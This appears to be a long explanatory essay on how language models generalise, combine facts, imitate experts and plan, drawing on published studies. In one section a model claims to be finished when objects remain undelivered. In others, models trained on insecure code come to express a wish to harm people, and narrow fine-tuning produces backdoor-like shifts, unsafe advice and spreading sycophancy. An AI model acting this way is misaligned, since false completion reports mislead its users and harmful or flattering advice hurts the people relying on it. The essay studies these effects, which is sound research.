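A model that learns that Raul lives in Paris may conclude that Raul speaks French. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, tested whether the same process also produces false conclusions. They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on invented people. For a fifth of these people, the training data gave two properties, such as a city and a language. For the rest, it gave only the first, and the model had to supply the second.

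Some pairs were real, such as Paris and French. Others matched cities with the wrong languages or joined causally unrelated properties, such as a sport and a kind of music. The table shows the average position of the expected answer among ten candidates, where 0 is first place. A model that ranked the languages first, but in random order, would average 2.

| Model | City and real language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
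|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

The models did best on the real pairs, which they already knew. They also tended to extend the arbitrary pairs to new people after seeing as few as four people with each pair. The effect was uneven, and Qwen did no better than chance on two of the arbitrary sets.

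Huang and colleagues call these conclusions hallucinations, which is a little harsh. If every Parisian whose programming language you know uses Java, Java is a reasonable guess for Raul, who also lives in Paris. A careful person would still be tentative about the guess, because living in Paris wouldn't obviously lead someone to use Java.

Their theory explains why training makes no such distinction. A small table can represent the network's weights, with 1 for each property a person has in the training data and x for the one that is missing.

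| | Lives in Paris | Speaks French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

For a simplified one-layer transformer, they proved that training favours weights with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. This sum tends to be small when the rows resemble one another. In our table

(nuclear norm)² = 3 + x² + 2|1 − x|

which is smallest at x = 1, so Raul speaks French. Nothing in the calculation would change if the second column were "Uses Java". The result depends on how the network stores its weights. When the researchers merged two of its matrices into one, it could no longer draw such conclusions.

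The process gives correct answers when properties that go together in the training data also go together elsewhere. In the clinic's records, treatment went with severe illness because of how the doctors chose whom to treat. A model that learned this association would be wrong about a clinic that treated everyone.

### Two facts without written steps

To name a typical food in City 50337, a model has to combine the identity of the city with a fact about France, which researchers call two-hop reasoning. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born.

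The training data included the combined question for 450 such chains, and the test used 243 others. The models recalled the separate facts very well and could combine them in a chain of thought. Without a chain of thought, they did no better than chance.

The order of the layers might explain part of this failure, but probably not all of it. A network runs its layers in sequence, so it has to identify Hay before it reaches the layer that stores Hay's birthplace. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, the order would be right about half the time. The models also kept failing when the researchers trained the marriages into early layers and the birthplaces into later ones.

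Results improved when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt. The same-document result is ambiguous, since a document that mentions both Russ and Showing could teach a direct link between them. A better test combined one invented fact with one real one. For example, the training data gave an invented person's favourite programming language as Scala, and the question asked who created that person's favourite language. The model can't have memorised the answers, because the people don't exist. Llama 3 8B got about 20% of these questions right without writing out its reasoning, although it could answer only about 65% of questions about the real facts alone.

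Balesni and colleagues suggest that learning "Russ is married to Hay" gives the network a representation of Hay that helps it produce the name but not look up further facts about Hay. If so, Scala may be easier because the network practiced both many times with Scala during pre-training, though the researchers do not explain the difference.

Later models do much better with real facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt used questions that models are unlikely to have seen, such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death.

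| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Always giving the most common answer would score under 5%. With four hops, every model was at or near chance.

For the Claude and Gemini results, the numbers from 1 to 300 followed each question. This filler contains no information about the answer, but it gives the network more tokens to compute with. Without it, Gemini scored 46% on two hops and Claude 17%. Users can't turn off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mode, so Greenblatt used a workaround, and there is a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated Gemini's score.

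In 2023 Leo Gao conjectured that models would keep struggling to combine facts in this way. One of Gao's test questions for 2026 was to add uranium's atomic number to the age at which Euler died. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each got it right in all 128 attempts.

### Does training select a character?

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task sometimes changes it so broadly that it seems to have taken on a different character. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to use 19th-century names for birds. It then behaved as if it lived in the 19th century, stating for example that the United States had 38 states. In another experiment, training a model on individually harmless facts led it to take on the character those facts together identified. A related effect is emergent misalignment, where a model trained to write insecure code also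 expresses a desire to harm people.

Marks and colleagues explain such results with the persona selection model. Pre-training, they argue, teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training provides evidence about which of them the assistant is, just as the numbers in the dice example were evidence for Four or Six. Someone who slips flaws into other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so training on such code makes a malicious assistant more probable. This also explains why the effect goes away when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, since a helpful character would then write it too. Researchers found internal evidence for this account in GPT-4o, where a feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment is also active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Still, Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat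 too strong to treat fine-tuning as only this kind of updating.

The persona account is difficult to use for predictions. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of a model to prefer sports teams from the American South and another to prefer teams from coastal states. Terry expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal. Both copies answered political questions quite differently from the original model, but their answers mostly resembled each other and had no clear partisan lean. The copies may just have learned to express opinions, which the original avoided, and they had become less coherent. A favourite team is weak evidence about a person's politics, so this result doesn't refute the account, but Terry's prediction was a reasonable application of it.

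More systematic evidence comes from Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, who trained five models to give unsafe advice in one field and measured how often they gave it in others. The two rates roughly followed a straight line on a suitable scale:

Φ⁻¹(rate in the new field) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained field)

The inverse of the normal distribution function, Φ⁻¹, stretches out rates near 0% and 100%. For medical training and do-it-yourself advice, a single line fitted all five models closely (R² = 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit). We would expect this if training in one field strengthened a trait that the model also uses in others.

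The slope β, however, depended on which layers the researchers trained. It was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Two models can therefore give unsafe medical advice equally often but unsafe repair advice at different rates. If training only updated the probabilities of characters, the same examples should favor the same character whichever layers changed. Excessive flattery spread to other fields almost completely whichever set of layers they trained.

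How far a trained habit spreads also depends on the instructions in the training prompts. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models on four habits under 15 instructions. One habit, mentioning goblins, was based on an incident in which OpenAI rewarded creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona and the metaphors spread to other conversations. Habits spread further when the instruction left the model's internal activity close to its default state. Distance from that state correlated with how narrowly a habit stayed with its training instruction, at 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other.

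The researchers then trained a playful persona to respond more like the default assistant before teaching it to be sycophantic. The difference in sycophancy under the training instruction and under other instructions fell from 26 points to 5.6. Making the persona more like other characters instead also reduced the difference, to between 11 and 14 points, so closeness to the default is only part of the explanation. Still, these results help explain why a habit can become part of the assistant in one case and remain part of a role in another.

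### What success depends on

Familiarity probably matters most. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* reports that the best models combined two facts 80% of the time when the link between them was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. In Greenblatt's test, Claude Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52% when the facts were better known, though Gemini 3 Pro's didn't improve. The description as a whole can be new if its parts are familiar, as with x + 883.

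Models need plenty of evidence, and it has to rule out the other descriptions. Five thousand distances are enough to identify Paris because each one rules out most of the globe. Terry's models trained on fewer than 100 answers to a single question, and those answers fit almost any political view. Longer chains of reasoning need far more data. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models from scratch and found that the data they needed grew exponentially with the number of reasoning steps, or hops.

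Larger models generally do better. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four hidden-fact tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. On three of these, it predicted the training examples no better than GPT-3.5 did, so its advantage must have come from using what it had learned. But newer models aren't always better. Claude Opus 4 outperformed Opus 4.5 on Greenblatt's questions.

Written reasoning can compensate for some of these limits. Chaudhry and colleagues trained models to reason in writing, and the benefit carried over to a separate set of facts. The usual remedy, adding reworded and recombined versions of some facts to the training data, did not measurably help with other facts. In the marriage example, models that had scored at chance could identify where Russ's spouse was born after writing "Hay".

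## Is predicting the right action the same as choosing it?

A language model working as an agent acts by writing commands. A program gives it a task and a list of possible commands, runs each command the model writes, and adds the result to the context before the model writes the next one. If the training text includes many records of competent people at work, the most probable next command is often a good one.

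We can write the prediction as a sum, much as Xie and colleagues did for in-context learning:

P(action | context) = Σ P(action | θ, context) × P(θ | context)

Here θ (theta) stands for whatever the expert knew or wanted that the context leaves out. If the context contains everything the expert relied on, predicting the expert's choice is the same as making it. A chess position is close to this, since both players see the whole board. A doctor's notes are different, because the doctor saw the patient and the reader did not.

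### Taking one's own choice as evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explained what goes wrong when the expert knows more than the model. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside.

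The model predicts the expert's games as well as anyone could without knowing where the prize is. It gives each box a probability of 1/2 beforehand, and once the expert opens box 1, it correctly infers where the prize is:

P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

Now the model has to choose for itself. It picks box 1 or box 2 at random, which is reasonable. But its choice then enters the context, where it looks exactly like a choice by the expert, so the same calculation gives a probability of 1 that the box is the right one, whichever box it picked. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. If the model had to bet before looking inside, it would bet everything on a box that has only a 50% chance of being right.

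The prize's position is a confounder, because in the records it determines both the choice and the result. It has no influence on the model's own choice, so that choice is an intervention and the adjustment formula applies:

P(prize | do(open 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

In general, after an action a and an observation o, the two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

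The remedy drops the factor P(a | θ), so the model learns from the effects of its action but not from having taken it. Whether this is right depends on the causal structure. If someone placed the prize in whichever box the player picked, the player would be justified in being certain that it was there.

The same mistake can happen with the clinic's records. The doctors gave the drug mostly to severe cases, so the word "treated" in a record is evidence of severe illness. If a model writes "treat" for a patient whose condition isn't given, and then interprets that word as if a doctor had written it, it will estimate the chance of recovery at 55% instead of the correct 70%.

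The error can reinforce itself over many steps. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose machine 1 is the best, but the model plays machine 3. If the model treats this as the expert's choice, the odds in favour of machine 3 over machine 1 are multiplied by 0.6 / 0.1, or 6. If the machine then pays nothing, the odds are multiplied by 0.25 / 0.75, or 1/3, so a losing play still doubles the odds in favour of the wrong machine.

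In one sample run, the model played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. It also settled on a wrong machine in a second run, but found the right one in a third. In three other runs, the model treated its past plays as interventions, and each time it explored more and ended up mostly playing the best machine. Six short runs are only an illustration, but the calculation explains their results.

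In a conversation, the equivalent is an assistant that guesses what is on a restaurant's menu and then treats the guess as if it came from someone who had read the menu. Ortega and colleagues point out that the effect is small when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew. It should be largest when the context is ambiguous and the model can't look anything up.

### Training on the model's own actions

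Ortega and colleagues solve this during training by letting the model act and then asking the expert what the right action would have been. The model's own choice stays in the history, but the penalty is −log P(expert's action). Since the model chose without knowing where the prize was, its choices carry no information about the prize's position, and over many games it learns not to treat them as evidence. It also learns to predict that the box it opens will contain the prize half the time.

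Recordings of experts can't replace this procedure. If the recorded expert opened box 1 and the model opens box 2, the recording doesn't show what happens next. A recording in which the expert opened box 2 doesn't help, because the prize was in a different place in that game. Adding more recordings doesn't solve the problem, because they were all made by experts who knew the answer. The network that Lampinen and colleagues trained on records of experiments avoided this problem because the expert's choices depended on results that were in the records.

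Reinforcement learning can also correct self-delusion, and it doesn't need an expert. A model rewarded for finding the prize learns that each box contains it half the time. Developers now train assistants extensively on the assistants' own outputs, so self-delusion in its pure form should mainly affect base models and models fine-tuned only on expert transcripts. But reinforcement learning corrects only errors that affect the reward. If the score doesn't change when the model says the prize is certainly in box 1, training won't remove the misplaced confidence.

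### When the right information is there and the model uses something else

An imitator can also go wrong when it sees everything the expert saw. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe a network that learns to drive by copying a human driver. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, while one with the dashboard covered has to learn to watch for pedestrians. Both predict the recorded driver's actions well. On the road, the first network never starts braking, because the light comes on only when the car brakes.

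They tested the idea by printing the player's previous action as a small number on the screen of Atari games. In Pong, networks trained with the number predicted held-out expert moves better than networks trained without it, but scored lower when they played. The researchers found the same pattern in an earlier study of driving in Grand Theft Auto V, in which one network also received the car's recent path.

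| Input | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and recent path | 0.834 | 144.9 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Image only | 0.989 | 269.0 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

A network trained to predict a person's actions can be highly accurate by copying the previous action, because people rarely change what they are doing from one moment to the next. Suppose a driver brakes once a minute, for two seconds, and a camera records ten frames a second. Only two of that minute's 600 frames contain a change of action. A network that repeats the previous action is right on 99.7% of the recorded frames, but it never starts to brake when it drives the car itself. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats this as a widespread special case of causal confusion and calls it the copycat problem.

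De Haan and colleagues' remedy again involves intervention. They trained one network to imitate the expert using any subset of the inputs, so it could act with or without using the dashboard light. To find the right subset, they either asked the expert what to do in situations where different subsets led to different actions, or let the network act on different subsets and compared the rewards.

Not everyone accepts the causal diagnosis. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) mentions a rival explanation, that an imitator's own actions lead it into situations the demonstrations didn't cover. The two explanations overlap, since the light is harmless until the imitator starts driving, and both are reasons to collect data while it acts.

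More data and larger networks may also help. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, trained small networks on a version of the brake-light problem in which the light shows whether the driver braked in the previous step. Deeper networks learned to respond to the obstacle faster than shallow ones. The researchers then trained models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on up to about 7,000 hours of people playing video games. To measure how much a model relied on its visual input, they replaced some frames with frames from other scenes in the same game and recorded how much its predictions changed. The predictions generally changed more with larger models and more data, except with the smallest data set.

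The score measures how much a model depends on the picture, which isn't quite the same as whether it responds to the right thing in it, and the score kept rising even after models had begun to overfit. Still, the toy problem shows why scale can work. Whenever an obstacle first appears, the driver brakes while the light is still off, so the recordings contain cases that separate the cause from its correlate. With enough of these cases, a network lowers its error by attending to the obstacle. If the light came on in the same frame as the braking, no recording would separate the cause from its correlate. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes a case of this kind in robotics, where one component can match part of its target exactly by copying its own input, and no amount of data makes copying a worse solution.

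### Causal confusion and scale

Kirk and Krueger (2022), in *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis*, applied the same worry to large models trained on fixed data sets. Suppose a man wears shorts and buys ice cream when it is sunny, and a model sees his clothes and purchases but never the weather. In their example, people in shorts buy ice cream 90% of the time in sunny weather and 25% of the time otherwise, so

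P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.90 × P(sun | shorts) + 0.25 × P(no sun | shorts)

(The post uses P(sun) instead of P(sun | shorts), but P(sun) would give the effect of making people wear shorts.) If 80% of the days when people wear shorts are sunny in one town and 40% in another, the figures are 77% and 51%. A model trained equally on both towns learns 64%, which is wrong for each, and more data in the same proportions won't change that. The model's input would need to identify the town.

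The problem gets worse when the model acts. A shopkeeper who can accurately predict from people's clothes who will buy ice cream still doesn't know whether handing out shorts would increase sales. Kirk and Krueger expected confusing correlation with causation to be a bigger obstacle for models that reason with human concepts than for models that are merely very capable.

Owain Evans replied that text is full of causal facts and rules, and that people also learn most of their science by reading. The authors agreed that models would learn some causal reasoning this way but doubted it would be robust.

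Another commenter argued that compression should lead larger models to drop a direct link from shorts to ice cream in favour of the true causal structure. As a model learns more about shorts, ice cream and the sun, the direct link becomes an inefficient way to store the facts. This seems right about how the model might organise its knowledge, but the correlation still helps prediction whenever the text doesn't mention the weather. A perfect predictor would encode both the correlation and its cause, and could still use the wrong one when asked for advice.

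A third reply was that deep networks can infer hidden variables such as the weather. The paper's answer was that a network might infer that such a variable exists but couldn't confirm it without labels or interventions. That is correct for a table of clothes and purchases, but ordinary text often names the town or mentions the heat, which supplies the missing label. The numerical argument is therefore weaker for language models than for models trained only on such tables.

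Kirk and Krueger were also unsure how much fine-tuning would help. More training on the same kind of prediction might only teach a model the correlations in the new data, whereas training through interaction could do better. Recent models' success on the causal exams described earlier is evidence against the more pessimistic reading, but it doesn't show what static data alone can achieve, because developers had also trained many of those models with reinforcement learning.

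### What competent action implies

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent able to make the best decision under a sufficiently wide range of changes to its surroundings must have learned a causal model of those surroundings.

The theorem concerns an agent with a known goal, whose decision affects its score but not the other variables that determine the score. The best decision must depend on the circumstances. The agent must respond optimally to each of a set of changes to its environment, which includes setting individual variables to chosen values and mixing such changes at random. The result holds for almost all environments of this kind. If the agent is only nearly optimal, its decisions still reveal an approximate causal model.

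The proof recovers the model from the points at which the agent changes its mind. Imagine an agent that earns a point for correctly labelling a machine as faulty or sound. We hold the machine's temperature high and want to know the probability p that it is faulty. With probability q, we replace it with a machine that is certain to work, and we tell the agent so. The probability of a fault is now (1 − q)p, and the best label changes when this falls to 1/2:

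p = 1 / (2(1 − q))

If the agent switches at q = 0.375, then p is 0.8. If it switches at q = 1/6 when we hold the temperature low, then p is 0.6 at low temperature, so a high temperature raises the chance of a fault by 20 percentage points. Repeating this with other variables shows which variables affect which others, and by how much.

This result leaves out agents whose actions change the situation they face next, which is what planning is about. Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, covered these. They assumed an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, in which every state is reachable from every other and the rules stay the same. The agent must be able to pursue goals made up of up to n successive subgoals, and for each goal its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Then its choices determine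 an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose a lever sometimes opens a gate, and we offer an agent a choice between two tasks that each involve pulling the lever 500 times. It succeeds at the first if the gate opens at most k times, and at the second if the gate opens more than k times. Its first move commits it to one of them. A competent agent picks the task more likely to succeed, so as we raise k, it switches from the second task to the first near the number of openings it should expect. A switch at k = 350 indicates that each pull has a probability of about 0.7 of opening the gate. For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 7 percentage points when n is 101 and 2 points when n is 1,001.

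Long goals are essential here. An agent that only needs to succeed at the next step has to know which lever is more likely to open the gate, but not how likely either is to open it. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind needn't have learned those probabilities.

These probabilities describe what happens when the agent acts, so they are knowledge about interventions, but they aren't a full causal model of why the gate opens. Richens and colleagues suggest that different abilities may require different amounts of causal knowledge, as in Pearl's hierarchy.

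Neither theorem establishes that any particular language model has a world model. That would require showing that the model performs nearly optimally across the whole required family of changes or goals, including strange ones like the 500 pulls. Good results on ordinary tasks are far from enough. Even for an agent that met this requirement, the theorems concern what an observer could work out from its choices. The knowledge could be spread through the weights in a form that the agent can't report or apply to a question in another format. It would also be limited to the environments in which the agent was competent, so skill at operating a website wouldn't imply knowledge about drugs.

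Later work relaxes some of the 2025 result's conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that don't see everything and whose choices are partly random. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) adds theorems about decisions under uncertainty. Others take the 2025 theorem as a reason to build world models deliberately. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites it as proof that general-purpose agents need world models, but also states that there is still no general-purpose world model for the environments in which language agents work. Both claims can be true if today's agents aren't general enough to meet the theorem's conditions.

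### Does understanding require action?

Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024), in *Generating meaning*, argue that living creatures have to predict and control how their own movements affect what they sense, and that passive training leaves this out, though it is more basic than making accurate predictions. By acting, a creature constantly tests its best model of the world, which the researchers regard as essential to genuine understanding. A generative AI system that has learned from a fixed collection of text or images has never had a prediction fail because of something it did.

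The two-box example supports part of this. A passive learner can't tell its own actions from an expert's, whereas even simple animals have signals that mark which sensations they caused. Ortega and colleagues draw the same parallel and mention that these signals may explain why people can't tickle themselves.

The argument is weaker as a claim about the limits of what passive data can teach. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025) concede in *Shared worlds, shared minds* that acting might be unnecessary if the data were large and varied enough to cover every relevant situation. They still object that a system that can't experiment is confined to what people already know. They also accept that interactive learning doesn't require a body, and give the example of a digital sports coach that learns from athletes' results which advice works.

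By that standard, a model trained by reinforcement learning in an interactive environment is no longer passive. When it edits a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries another edit, it tests its expectations against a result that it caused. The new mathematical proofs show that such a model can go beyond what people have already written. It still has no body, though, and the feedback may be only a check on the answer.

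How much such training adds depends on the feedback the model receives. A single score for a finished answer indicates only that something worked. An environment that responds after every step provides much more information, but the model benefits fully only if it is trained to predict those responses. *Qwen-AgentWorld* observes that research on language agents has focused almost entirely on choosing actions, and proposes training models to predict the environment's next state as well. *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* argues that acting well requires a model of P(X | do(A)), which predicting a static data set doesn't directly provide.

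The rest of Pezzulo and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on how the model was trained. They hold that an organism's model of the world is built around its own needs, such as keeping its body alive, and reinforcement learning on software tasks provides nothing comparable. Whether understanding requires such needs depends on what "understanding" means. A system could correctly predict what a drug would do to a patient without a stake in the outcome. The more practical limit is that interaction teaches a model only about the environments it has acted in. Training on software lets it test its expectations about programs, but its knowledge of the clinic's drug still comes from what other people did and wrote down.

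## How well do models plan and act in unfamiliar settings?

Planning means choosing a series of actions by working out what each one will do. Researchers often test it with Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a robot hand arranges blocks into stacks. The hand can pick up a block, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. It holds one block at a time and can't move a block that has another on top. Suppose A sits on B, B and C are on the table, and the goal is to have B on C. The hand must move A before it can pick up B, so the shortest plan is to unstack A from B, put A down, pick up B and stack it on C.

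*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that 39 of 50 people (78%) found a valid plan for a problem of this kind. GPT-4 solved a little over a third of such problems, and almost none when the researchers disguised the words. In a further experiment, reported in the paper's later version, 33 of 48 people succeeded with a model's help, compared with 39 of 49 without it. In *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests, the same researchers called the models of the time "pretty ineffective in reasoning about actions and change".

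### The same puzzle in other words

In the disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, picking up a block is called "attack", putting one down is called "succumb" and stacking is called "overcome". The prompt still describes when each action is possible and what it changes. *AlgoPilot* (2026) explains that a model has to infer what the actions do from these descriptions alone.

Swapping the words back turns every valid plan for the disguised puzzle into a valid plan for the original. A conventional planning program searches through sequences of actions and ignores what the words mean, so it does equally well on both. A model that relies on having read about stacks of blocks should do worse on the disguised version. As with addition in base 9, a lower score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability to plan, particularly since "attack" and "succumb" have misleading associations. Any remaining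 success is stronger evidence that it has the ability, since familiar words can't explain it.

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) took 40 Blocksworld problems and replaced a growing share of the names with meaningless strings. Qwen 2.5-72B, a model from 2024, solved 27 problems with the ordinary names and 16 with all of them replaced. More of its plans contained actions that were badly formed or impossible at that point. Only the names had changed, so they must have caused the drop. But a badly formed action may be a mistake in copying a strange string rather than a failure to see what the action would do. The model also had to return only the finished plan, so it couldn't reason in writing first.

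Models trained to reason before answering have done much better. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), a model from OpenAI's o1 family solved 247 of 600 disguised problems. A conventional planner solved all 600, taking about a quarter of a second per problem, compared with 82 seconds for the model.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they have since updated with newer models. Their Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench, and some plans take over 1,000 steps. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains, such as delivering packages or pushing boxes around a grid, and made a disguised copy of each with random strings for names. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. For comparison, the table includes Scorpion Maidu,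 a conventional planner that won a category of the 2023 international planning competition. It had 30 minutes for each problem.

| Solver | Blocksworld (of 45) | Disguised | All domains (of 360) | Disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 | 245 | 231 |
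| Scorpion Maidu | 29 | 29 | 234 | 234 |

The earlier finding that models can't plan when a problem uses unfamiliar words no longer holds for the best models. When unfamiliar words replaced the usual ones, GPT-4.1 solved no problems, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer than before, and Gemini 3 Pro solved more Blocksworld problems than it had with the usual words.

### Recognising a puzzle and solving it

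Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised the disguised domains. Its written reasoning shows that it consistently identified Blocksworld and three others from their rules alone. For instance, it recognised a grid with objects to push as Sokoban, a well-known box-pushing game. This is strong context interpretation, and it could have led the model to strategies described in its training data.

The model never identified the other four domains. Disguising the problems reduced the number it solved from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in those it didn't. The loss was seven problems in both groups, so recognition is unlikely to explain the model's success on disguised problems. However, its reasoning was much longer without the original words.

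Blocksworld itself turns out to be a poor test of looking ahead. The model often used a standard recipe, which is to put every block on the table and then build the stacks from the bottom. The recipe always works and requires no search, so a system that merely recognised the puzzle could follow it. It would still have to keep track of where every block was. If a model got each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete a plan of 200 steps with probability

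0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

and several models produced valid plans longer than that. GPT-5 found one of 1,729 steps in a domain about lifts.

Sokoban is more demanding because the player has to foresee that a box pushed into a corner will stay there. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems, and the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 22. In a domain about tightening nuts with spanners, where the same few actions repeat, the model solved all 45 problems and the planner solved 30. So models are strongest where repeating a pattern is enough and weaker where a wrong move can make the goal unreachable. Still, a system with no grasp of consequences would solve far fewer than 15 of these hard Sokoban problems. The study accepted any valid plan. Finding the shortest one is harder, and conventional planners are still clearly better at it.

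### Planning a line of verse

These models write out long reasoning before they answer, so much of the planning may take place in the text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for planning that happens before a model writes anything. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found internal activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. They had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

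The researchers altered this activity to test whether it shaped the line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. These are interventions in Pearl's sense, and they make the study convincing because the activity alone might have been a by-product with no effect on the writing.

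The model had chosen the word that would end the line and then written towards it, so a model that predicts the next word can also consider words beyond it. But the rhyme scheme was part of the context, and the model only had to foresee its own next few words. A context interpreter could do this if it looked a line ahead. Acting in an environment is different, because the model can't choose how the environment responds.

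### Games without instructions

In Jordan, Hakimov and Schlangen's *Plant in Cupboard, Orange on Table, Book on Shelf*, early-2025 models had to deliver three objects to the right places in a simulated house by typing commands. They could see only the room they were in, and objects were sometimes inside closed cupboards. OpenAI's o3-mini completed 73% of the episodes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67%. In another 26% of its episodes, Claude announced that it had finished when some objects were still undelivered.

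In half of the episodes, the models also had to list their next few actions each turn, which made the task harder, especially for smaller models. Early in an episode, they tended to write steps like "find apple and table", which names a goal and isn't a command the game accepts. Common knowledge helps in a house, where plates are usually in the kitchen, so a model that interprets context well starts with an advantage.

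The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games, to remove that head start. The player gets no instructions or stated goal and has to learn what the controls do by using them. The score depends on how far the player gets and how many actions it needs. People can solve all the games, but frontier models scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains much about the early scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. In the most common failure, a model noticed what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 saw within six moves that one control turned a container and another dipped it in paint. It never worked out that it could copy the target picture by turning the container and then dipping it.

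The models also kept mistaking the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted moves on rules that didn't apply. We would expect a context interpreter to fail this way, since the screen resembled a game in the training data and the model produced moves that fitted that game. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a theory that was often false, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but didn't commit to it.

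### Keeping a theory in mind

Part of the problem was memory. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI found the low score puzzling in a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the two settings, which kept the reasoning from one step to the next and summarised older material when the context filled up.

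GPT-6 Astra made the largest jump. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September on the standard setup, where it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models that preserves their reasoning. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% and 100% respectively, according to ARC Prize figures in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

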